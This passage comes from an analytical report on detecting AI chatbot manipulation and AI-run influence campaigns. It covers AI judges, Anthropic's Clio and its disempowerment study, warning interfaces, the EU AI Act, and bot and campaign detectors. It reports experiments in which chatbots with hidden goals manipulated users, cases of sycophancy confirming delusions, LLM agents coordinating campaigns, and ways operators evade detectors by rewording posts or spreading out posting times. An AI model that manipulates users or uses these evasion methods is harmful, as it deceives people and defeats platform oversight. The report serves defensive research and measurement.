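*What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), which labels how speakers manipulate information, reports agreement between two people at a kappa of 0.78. They had the full evidence behind each label, which someone watching the conversation would not have, so the figure is weak evidence of how well people recognise manipulation from the conversation alone. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, two of the researchers agreed at a kappa of 0.66.

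Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly every conversation has the feature in question. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) in sessions where a chatbot helped with creative writing. They found it almost everywhere, but their kappa was only 0.11. Suppose two people each mark 95 of 100 conversations as sycophantic and agree on 92. Marking conversations at random at those rates would produce about 90 matching answers, so kappa is only 0.16 despite 92% agreement.

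AI judges do well on clear cases of manipulation but worse on harder ones. Google DeepMind researchers built a judge that looks for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 95% accurate on clear examples labelled by outside experts, with 93% precision and 94% recall. Its accuracy was only 57% on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, measured against ordinary people's labels.

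| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between AI and people |
|---|---|---|
| *What People Choose Not to Say* | Kappa 0.78 | Kappa 0.82 |
| *When Chatbots Accommodate* | Kappa 0.66 | Kappa 0.59 and 0.70 |
| Akbulut and colleagues, hard cases | Alpha −0.05 (experts and laypeople) | Alpha 0.15 (experts and AI judge) |

Akbulut and colleagues take the last row as a sign that their judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. But an alpha of 0.15 is close to chance, and it comes from a small sample. The hard cases may have no settled answer for a detector to learn.

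*CogManip* (2026) had people and an AI judge score 1,680 dialogues for manipulation. The judge's scores mostly fell between 20 and 40, while some people used the whole range from 0 to 120. After the researchers put everyone's scores on the same scale, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's was 0.46. The judge's scores therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in people's, although the paper calls the correlation strong evidence of consistency.

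Automated labelling can also miss the behaviour that matters most. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, the AI labeller caught only 31% to 46% of the turns in which a chatbot agreed with a user's belief, depending on whose labels it was compared with. It tended to label the turns it missed as emotional validation. A monitor with this weakness would miss much of the agreement that lets a delusion grow.

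### Whether manipulative cues predict changes in belief

Detecting cues would still be a good way to find harmful conversations if people changed their minds more in conversations with more cues. Akbulut and colleagues tested this in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment choice or a health supplement from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds or read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards they rated their view again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

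In both conditions, the model had a hidden goal of pushing the participant in one direction. In one, it was also instructed to use specific manipulative cues. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation, and its instructions did not mention such cues.

In the policy conversations, the AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions did better than the cards on three of the four measures of belief and action, with no significant difference between the two versions. However, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening existing leanings about investments and at reversing preferences about supplements.

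Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while disparaging other groups and raising doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those cues look less effective than they are.

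Shen and colleagues found a similar gap between automated scores and belief change in conversations about everyday advice. They had 1,035 people discuss a practical question with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a related belief before and after. The researchers then scored the transcripts on nine measures, using prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and judging persuasion. Only one measure, an overall rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5, correlated significantly with how far beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. The correlation for the MentalManip prompt was −0.02. GPT-4o did all the scoring, so a classifier trained on the labelled dialogues might do better.

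Predicting belief change directly worked better. Four language models were given the transcript and the participant's first rating, and their predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little difference. The typical error was still about 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale, hardly better than assuming everyone's belief moved by the average amount. Some of the predictive power may come from the first rating, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

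Cue detectors can still be useful for counting attempts to bypass someone's judgement. Akbulut and colleagues treat such an attempt as a harm in itself, even when the attempt fails. But a company that trained its model to use fewer cues could not assume that the model had become less influential. The earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that factual claims persuade better than rhetorical techniques also supports this caution.

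### How Clio summarises private conversations

AI companies hold far more evidence than any experiment, but the conversations are private and too numerous for staff to read. Anthropic's answer is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe as a way to find patterns without anyone reading the raw conversations. It works in several steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
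2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the descriptions into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of too few.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
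5. Another check by a model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts see only the summaries, arranged from broad categories to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. When they audited its output for 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters. They give no mathematical guarantee of privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

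This design is suited to detecting manipulation that recurs across many accounts, such as a chatbot that often discourages users from seeing a therapist. But the rule that protects people in small clusters also hides rare patterns, so if a chatbot manipulated one person in an unusual way, the results would probably not show it.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They combined Clio with ratings of individual conversations, so that rare cases could still count towards the totals. They measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. This is broader than manipulation, because users often ask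 the chatbot to decide for them.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation for the three risks on a four-level scale from none to severe. It also rated four conditions that might make the risks worse, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI. For conversations with moderate or severe risk, it checked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them.

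| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Severe user vulnerability | About 0.3% | 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Distorted beliefs usually arose when Claude emphatically confirmed what users already suspected, such as that their family or the government was spying on them. Outright fabrication was rare. In most clusters about distorted beliefs, the problem escalated during the conversation, which is another reason for a detector to analyze the whole conversation.

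The evidence behind the ratings is thin. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare with the model's. Opus matched 74% of them exactly and was within one level on 96%. Being within one level is a lenient test, because a program that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku's screening discarded about 12% of those that received a moderate or severe rating when fully rated.

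False alarms could matter even more. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, and Opus would produce about 1,100 if it wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe for distorted beliefs. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate of 1%. Sharma and colleagues say their results should not be read as precise estimates. The figures for harm that had already happened could also be too low, since people rarely return to the same chat to report that they regret following its advice.

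### Why users' reactions can't fill the gap

A transcript shows what the AI system tried to do and sometimes how the user replied, but rarely whether a belief lasted or what the person would have believed without the conversation. Asking users might not fill these gaps, because they may like the conversations that harm them.

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, probably because those signs often included regret. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. Still, a company that relied on complaints would tend to miss harms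 that users hadn't noticed.

Users also overlook manipulation when asked to look for it. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. They flagged sycophancy only 4% of the time and followed the advice that came with it 77% of the time.

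The same experiment tested a browser tool that reads each reply with an open-weight model and warns the user when it detects manipulation. These warnings reduced how often people followed manipulative recommendations, from 72% to 54%, although people didn't flag more replies themselves. A version that made people type a response to the warning had no significant effect. Each condition had only about 30 people, so these differences are uncertain.

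A larger experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues found a stronger effect. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Their interface, DISARM (unrelated to the catalogue of influence techniques with the same name), pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives. People who saw these notices moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than people who didn't. The notices exposed incentives as well as tactics, so it is unclear how much detecting the tactics contributed. Every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative, so the experiment didn't measure how much false warnings would reduce trust in good advice.

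### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation by AI systems. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. For manipulative techniques, the distortion must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

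Akbulut and colleagues note that this defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome, which is the part that transcripts show least well.

| What a regulator would have to show | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A manipulative technique or an exploited vulnerability | Transcripts | People disagree about hard cases |
| An aim or effect of distorting behaviour | System prompts and company documents, or an experiment | Incentives from training may leave no written instruction |
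| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | An experiment with a comparison group | It shows an average effect, not what one person would have done |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Medical or financial records, or similar past cases | Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test for it |

The wording does help regulators in two ways. They can rely on a system's aim instead of measuring its effect on behaviour, so a system prompt that told a chatbot to frighten elderly users into buying insurance would be valuable evidence. They can also act before anyone is harmed if they can show that the harm is reasonably likely.

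A companion app that pressures users not to leave would be a harder case. A regulator could document the tactic from a single reply, but a user staying for another ten minutes is unlikely to count as significant harm. To show such harm, the regulator would probably need to follow heavy users for months and compare them with similar people who used an app without the tactic.

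## How detection holds up when operators adapt

Influence operators can see which of their accounts a platform removes, and platforms and researchers often publish what gave a network away. An operator who reads those reports can drop the giveaway from the next campaign. Most published detection scores come from tests on archived campaigns, whose operators had no chance to respond to the detector. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the detectors would work today.

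Removals can lower a detector's future recall even if no operator learns anything from them. Suppose that 60 of 100 operators post on rigid schedules and 40 don't, and that a detector catches 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its recall is 62%. If the 62 operators it caught give up and the other 38 run new campaigns in the same style, it will catch only about 31% of those campaigns, because 32 of the 38 remaining operators don't post on rigid schedules.

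As the tests of IOHunter showed, a detector can also fail on a new operator who isn't trying to evade it. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested detectors that used the text of posts, how the posts spread, or both, on state-backed Twitter operations. The average F1 was 0.84 to 0.92 when the training and test accounts worked for the same state, and 0.52 to 0.55 when they worked for different ones. Any loss from deliberate evasion would add to that drop.

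Xiong and colleagues recommend testing for such losses before a detector goes into use, for example by training it on past elections and testing it on current discussions, or by training it on X and testing it on Mastodon. They also recommend comparing bots with real users who post just as often but don't coordinate, because a random sample of users makes the task too easy.

Defenders can also train detectors against simulated operators that adapt. Tian and Rizoiu built agents that choose the emotion, type and timing of each post, and had them train in turn against a detector. They then trained a new detector on the resulting agents, from easiest to hardest. It missed 65% fewer adaptive agents than a detector trained only on archived campaigns, with a similar false-alarm rate. On operators it had never seen, its F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the other detector. The result on unseen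 operators is probably more informative, because the adaptive agents came from the same framework as the new detector's training and could vary only three things.

### Campaigns planted among real Telegram channels

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much worse individual detectors perform when a campaign changes its habits. The researchers collected about 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels had posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war in Gaza and the war between Israel and Iran. Without posting anything on Telegram, they then added artificial campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels to the data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign.

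A language model wrote the planted channels' posts. Each channel copied the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news. In most versions, it also published four narrative posts a day promoting the campaign's made-up story. The researchers varied whether the channels copied or reworded the narrative, whether they posted it within five minutes of each other or over six hours, and whether they included a link. They tested 20 versions and generated each one three times.

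Five detectors scored every channel over two weeks:

- **Identical text** looks for two channels that post the same text within an hour.
- **Shared links** looks for two channels that post the same link within an hour.
- **Synchrony** looks for channels that post in the same two-minute windows more often than their activity levels predict.
- **Word overlap** looks for posts within six hours of each other that use nearly the same words.
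- **Semantic similarity** represents the meaning of each post as a list of numbers and looks for close matches within six hours, including matches between English and Russian.

The table gives the AUC of each detector for campaigns of ten channels that shared no links.

| Detector | Copied, posted together | Reworded, posted together | Reworded, spread over six hours | Reworded, spread out, one narrative post a day |
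|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Shared links | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Synchrony | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Word overlap | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Semantic similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

Identical-text detection went from perfect to no better than chance when the channels reworded the narrative. Across all versions, synchrony detection had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when channels posted together and 0.42 to 0.54 when they didn't. Shared-link detection was perfect when the posts contained a link but didn't work without one. Word-overlap detection declined more gradually. It also did worse on vague stories with no distinctive names, which partly explains its lower score in the last column.

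Semantic similarity found every campaign that published four narrative posts a day, even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. At one post a day, its AUC was still 0.94 for reworded narratives and 0.87 when each channel restated the claim in its borrowed voice. But precision among the ten highest-scoring channels fell to 0.10 and 0.03, so an analyst who checked those ten would typically find one campaign member in the first case and none in the second.

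The detector's scoring method helps explain this. It measures the tie between two channels by dividing their number of matching posts by the square root of the product of their post counts. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Suppose narrative posts always match each other and ordinary posts never match anything. A channel with four narrative posts among 14 posts a day has ties of 4 ÷ 14, or 0.29, and a score of 1.43. With one narrative post among 11, its score is 0.45.

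In one week of the real data, the median score was 0.14 and a tenth of the channels scored above 0.44. The louder campaign would stand out, but the quiet one would be mixed in with the real channels that resemble each other most, such as news aggregators that relay the same agencies. Lowering the threshold enough to find eight of the quiet campaign's ten channels, which restated the claim in their own voices, would also flag about 17% of the real channels, or roughly 30. These errors fell unevenly across political groups.

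The experiment leaves out some evidence that a real investigator would have. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested each detector separately and didn't use account history or detectors of machine-written text. Their planted channels had only two weeks of history, while real operations often use older accounts, build credibility over months or employ people. The campaigns also didn't react to being detected, because the researchers fixed each version in advance. The results therefore show how well each detector works once a campaign stops producing the signal it looks for, but not how quickly real operators would adapt.

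### When the background is simulated too

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns inside a simulated copy of this part of Telegram. A language model controlled 100 of the channels, and the program replayed real posts from 20 official and state-media channels. Every detector failed, including semantic similarity, which had found this kind of campaign perfectly in the real data but had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61 in the simulation. At the threshold that caught 80% of the campaign's channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 other channels.

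The main reason was that the simulated channels were too similar to each other. With no campaign present, their median score was 6.1, about 40 times that of the real channels. One model wrote all their posts in response to the same news, so even their ordinary posts looked like a coordinated campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that posts on real platforms could also become more alike as people write more of them with AI. The effect would presumably be weaker there, since people use different models and ask them for different things.

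In the simulation, the planted channels also published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten. By the earlier calculation, this change alone would lower their score from 1.43 to about 0.40, so the detector might have performed poorly even against a realistic background. Antonakaki and Ioannidis think the similarity of the background mattered much more, but the experiment did not test the two factors separately.

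These failures complicate Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to test detectors in simulations, because a useful detector can also look worthless if the simulated ordinary users are all alike.

In some runs, ordinary simulated channels could read the campaign's posts, and between 10 and 15 of them restated its story in their own posts. None did so when they couldn't see the campaign. The detector often wrongly flagged these persuaded channels as members. In each of the two runs with reworded narratives, it flagged 11 of the 15 persuaded channels, but about eight would be expected by chance because it flagged more than half of all ordinary channels.

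The numbers are therefore weak evidence that being persuaded makes a channel more likely to be flagged, although the problem is plausible. Someone who takes up a campaign's message will write posts like those of its members, and a detector that compares only content can't tell them apart. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at account history, how a channel's position in the network changes, and who influenced whom.

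### Account detectors and simulated bots

*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test of detectors that score individual accounts. The researchers simulated 1,000 bots in six news forums on Reddit, alongside the recorded activity of 1,907 real users. GPT-4o mini wrote the bots' posts and chose what they replied to. The researchers based the bots' profiles and activity levels on statistics from real users. They then trained and tested 11 detectors on the new dataset, BotSim-24, and on five older ones. The table gives the accuracy of three of the detectors.

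| What the detector uses | Cresci-15 (2015) | TwiBot-20 (2020) | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of posts | 96% | 71% | 51% |
| Profile and activity statistics | 97% | 85% | 76% |
| Text, statistics and links between accounts | 98.5% | 87% | 90% |

The text detector was less accurate on BotSim-24 than a program that called every account human, which would be right 66% of the time. It had also trained on examples of the same bots, so updating a detector with recent cases would not necessarily have fixed the problem. The comparison between datasets is rough, however, because a low score can reflect bad data as well as better bots. All 11 detectors also did poorly on TwiBot-22, a dataset of ordinary Twitter bots, probably because many of its labels are unreliable.

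The high score in the last row is partly an artefact. Qiao and colleagues recorded the human activity before they ran the bots, so bots could reply to people but people never replied to bots. A detector that uses the links between accounts could learn this difference, which would not exist on a real platform. When the researchers reversed the direction of some links to imitate replies from people, accuracy declined at first. They expect such detectors to become less reliable as people interact with bots more often.

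Detectors have improved since then. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector designed for bots that use language models, and reports better results than 11 earlier methods on both BotSim-24 and the fox8 botnet. But both datasets are fixed records of bots from 2024 or earlier, so the results show that defenders can catch up with known bots, not how long their advantage would last if operators changed their bots in response.

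### Coordination without central direction

A campaign run by AI agents may not need a person to write its script or schedule its posts. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 40 ordinary agents and 10 campaign agents that had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. Nobody told the campaign agents how to coordinate. In the simplest setting, they knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met in a private channel every five rounds, proposed tactics and received a shared strategy.

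Campaign agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as well as those that planned as a group. When the agents shared only a common goal, 82% of their reposts were of other campaign agents' posts. That share was 96% when they knew their teammates and 94% with group planning. Some agents explained that they were repeating messages that had already done well for a teammate. When agents coordinate only by knowing their teammates, there is no central scheduler for a platform to find.

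The agents still left strong signs of coordination. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. They also reposted the same content more often, with similarity scores of 0.28 to 0.35 against 0.11. Both measures rose as the agents became better organised. Detectors that compare accounts' behaviour don't depend on there being a human organiser, so they could in principle work on such a group.

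This is encouraging for defenders, but the agents were not told to avoid detection, and promoting the same candidate and hashtag would make anyone's posts more alike. Orlando and colleagues ran each setting only three times with 50 agents and did not test actual detectors. The simulation is stronger evidence that agents can organise themselves than that detectors would catch agents trying to hide their coordination.

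### Slower posting on X

Some real campaigns seem to have become quieter. *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis by the contractor Two Six Technologies, covers covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It reports that the accounts posted half as much, and at a slower pace, and that more of the pro-Russian accounts were inactive for a long stretch each day, as if asleep. The number of active accounts fluctuated between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country without a major increase, and operators reused old accounts for new campaigns.

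AI seems to have changed the content of posts more than their number. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled for pro-Russian accounts and doubled for pro-Chinese ones. The median pro-Russian account used six languages, up from two in 2024, an increase that Two Six Technologies attributes to AI translation. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report for NATO's strategic communications centre, cites a finding by the Israeli company Cyabra that newer fake accounts join existing conversations instead of posting high volumes of spam. Ariyarathne and colleagues cite earlier research in which coordinated accounts changed their posting intervals and language to resemble genuine communities.

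Two Six Technologies attributes the changes partly to operators trying to avoid platforms' bot detection. That is plausible, but X may have removed the fastest accounts, which would make the remaining ones slower on average even if no operator had changed anything. The company's detection method could also affect the trend. It averaged 86% precision and 83% recall across its models, but it excludes both accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine and throwaway accounts that promote a single story. The first group may contain the best-hidden accounts. The second would probably include much of the October 2026 wave from the Russian operation Doppelgänger. That wave was fast and large, so not every operation has slowed down.

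### What evasion costs the operator

A detector that operators can evade may still be worth running if evasion makes their campaigns more expensive or less effective. Schroeder and colleagues argue that technical defences should aim to make attacks more complicated and costly, since foolproof prevention is unrealistic. On this view, a detector has partly succeeded if a campaign cuts its posts by three-quarters to avoid it.

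*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In its simulation, 80 AI agents argued for a minority view among 200 simulated people. When the agents posted in every round, they clearly increased support for the view. Posting in every fourth round had a weaker effect, and posting in every eighth had almost none. Groups of 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect even when they posted in every round. But the simulated people were language models with profiles based on Reddit users, so the results may not apply to real audiences.

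An operator could make up for slower posting by using more accounts. Suppose that 1,000 accounts each publish four posts a day, and that an account can publish only one a day without being caught. The operator would then need 3,000 more accounts to keep publishing 4,000 posts a day. These extra accounts would cost about €39 on X or €2,145 on the Russian network VKontakte, at the late-2025 prices that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report. If only one in ten purchased accounts became operational, as with the Israeli company IntelEye, the cost would rise to about €390 or €21,450. None of these sums would deter a state, and the prices for X would deter almost no one.

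The price of an account does not include the cost of finding an audience for it. Two Six Technologies found that the typical covert account received one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers, and these accounts averaged 17 to 22 engagements per post. An operator who bought 3,000 new accounts could post as much as before but would not regain the audience of even one of these 15 accounts.

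A larger network can also be easier to find. In the Telegram experiment, the AUC of word-overlap detection for staggered, reworded campaigns rose from 0.63 with five channels to 0.88 with ten and 0.95 with twenty. Each channel in a larger campaign has more chances of a close match because there are more channels to compare it with. The campaign channels all published four narrative posts a day, so it is unclear how much of this advantage would remain at one post a day.

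Operators who want attention may also face a trade-off between attracting engagement and evading detection. Tian and Rizoiu found that simulated agents trained to seek engagement became easier to detect, because they learned the fast, emotional reposting that had exposed archived campaigns. But agents that had learned to attract engagement before training against the detector kept their lead in engagement after they learned to evade it. The engagement figures were a model's predictions, so this is only weak evidence that a real operator could attract engagement while evading detection.

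Reach can also matter more than the number of accounts. In another experiment by He and colleagues, a single AI agent whose posts reached everyone in a group of 50 simulated people raised support for its view from 10% to 43%. If real audiences behaved at all similarly, removing one account with a large real audience could disrupt an operation more than removing thousands that nobody reads, so the number of accounts removed would be a poor measure of disruption.

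### Signals that are harder to change

Detectors should hold up better when they rely on evidence that is expensive to replace. The costs in this table are rough judgements.

| Signal | Cost of changing it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Very low | Identical-text detection fell to chance on Telegram |
| Posting times | Low | Synchrony detection also fell to chance |
| Account age | Low to moderate, since old accounts are for sale | Most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old |
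| Payment records | Moderate | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could trace only four of ten payments to sellers of fake engagement from end to end |
| Websites and servers | Moderate | The investigations firm Alethea used shared infrastructure to connect activity around elections in three countries |
| Real followers | High | Few of the accounts that Two Six Technologies found had many |

*Beyond Content* (2026) makes a related distinction between content, which operators can easily disguise, and patterns of behaviour, which tend to persist. The Telegram results suggest that behaviour is too broad a category, because posting times are also behaviour and detecting synchronised posting failed as completely as detecting identical text.

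*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared signals that are easy for operators to change with signals that are harder to change, using 2,432 Twitter accounts. A classifier that used account age, follower counts and other profile data had an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.84 for one that used the account's description and a single tweet. Katyal then edited the bots' tweets to contain more human-like numbers of links, hashtags and mentions, which lowered the text classifier's AUC to 0.79. Replacing that classifier's inputs with typical human values lowered its AUC to 0.47. The other classifier's AUC couldn't change, because none of its inputs came from the tweets.

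The 0.98 figure is probably too optimistic for current use. The data are from 2017 and 2018, and 46% of the human accounts were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. Many of the humans were therefore well known, and an ordinary person with a new account and few followers would look more like a bot. X has also sold verification since late 2022, so operators can now buy a signal that used to be hard to get.

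Account age has similarly become a less useful signal. Katyal notes that operators can buy old accounts, or build up ordinary-looking activity for years before using them. A purchased account may still be detectable if it posted about a hobby for six years and then switched to coordinated political posts. Ariyarathne and colleagues' method looks for such changes in habits, but an account that its operator has run patiently from the start would not show one.

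Payment records and server logs can show that accounts with no visible connection have the same owner. Platforms and governments can obtain these records, so finding well-disguised campaigns falls mainly to them.

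## Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

A detector can fail even if operators never adapt to it. Campaign accounts on a large platform are probably much rarer than the fakes in the earlier example, which were one in 100, so even if a detector scores well, most of the accounts it flags will be innocent.

A more realistic hypothetical is a platform with 500 million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to campaigns. The base rate is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

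### Deriving precision from Bayes' rule

Precision is the probability that an account belongs to a campaign, given that the detector flagged it. Bayes' rule relates this to the reverse probability, that the detector flags an account given that it belongs to a campaign:

P(campaign | flag) = P(flag | campaign) × P(campaign) ÷ P(flag)

The first term on the right is recall and the second is the base rate. The last term, the share of all accounts that get a flag, has two parts: campaign accounts that the detector catches and innocent accounts that it flags by mistake. This gives:

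precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the example, this is (0.9 × 0.0002) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.01 × 0.9998), or about 1.8%. The detector catches 90,000 campaign accounts and wrongly flags about 5 million of the 499.9 million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 57 is correct.

Each flag is still strong evidence. A campaign account is 90 times as likely to get one as an innocent account, so a flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a campaign by 90. But those odds start at 1 to 4,999, so they only reach about 1 to 56.

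The next table keeps recall at 90% and changes the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 million | 0.4% |
| 1% | 5 million | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 64% |
| 0.002% | 10,000 | 90% |

A precision of 90% therefore requires a false-positive rate of about one in 50,000, or 0.002%. Better recall hardly helps. A detector that caught every campaign account but still flagged 1% of innocent ones would have a precision of 2%. Giving up recall to reduce false positives is often better. A stricter threshold that caught only 30% of campaign accounts but flagged 0.002% of innocent ones would have a precision of 75%.

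Most published tests are too small to show that a detector is this accurate. The bot collections that Ariyarathne and colleagues used contain 42,773 human accounts, a large number for this field. If a detector flagged none of them, researchers could be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate was below about 0.007%. At that rate, precision in the example would be 72%. The test would also need innocent accounts like those on the platform, which many collections lack.

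### The same problem in computer security

The argument comes from research on software that detects break-ins to computer networks. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office network that produced 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion but wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless events, only 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

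Several of the systems that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this network would need. The best came close, but their results may have been too favourable. In one large evaluation, detection rates fell sharply on new kinds of attack while false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic. Tests of detectors for influence operations may also underestimate false alarms if researchers use new campaigns but familiar kinds of innocent users.

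Axelsson concluded that false alarms should be compared with the number of real intrusions, not the number of harmless events. Meta has published both kinds of figure for its content moderation. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. For 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million.

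Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one enforcement action in 12 was a mistake. Those averages cover all of Meta's policies. Common violations presumably account for most of the actions, so the averages could stay above 90% even if most flags for influence operations were wrong.

### Botometer's false positives

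Social scientists had this problem with Botometer. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected Botometer scores for 4,134 Twitter accounts over three months in 2019. They mostly chose easy cases, such as members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots. Botometer's AUC on these accounts was 0.85.

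They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, matching an earlier estimate for Twitter. The AUC stayed the same, but at a threshold used in a published study, precision was only 59% and recall 20%. When the human accounts were all German politicians, precision was 24% and recall 10%.

The first pair of figures implies a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, about one in 600 flags would be correct in the 500-million-account example.

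The scores were also unstable. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots and 7.4% of the German politicians had scores both above and below the threshold. A monitor that rescanned accounts every day and flagged them the first time their scores crossed the threshold would therefore flag more innocent people than a single scan would.

Botometer's creators replied that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the accounts of the 27 wrongly flagged politicians and found behavior that might count as automation in only one. Most of the others had been inactive. A newer version of Botometer performed better overall, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought it could still have trouble with other languages and changes over time.

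### How rare campaign accounts are

Nobody knows the base rate. The most widely quoted figures are for fake accounts, most of which probably have nothing to do with influence operations. In a report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Social Media Today reports that Meta long put the figure at 5%, then lowered it to 3% and later raised it to 4%.

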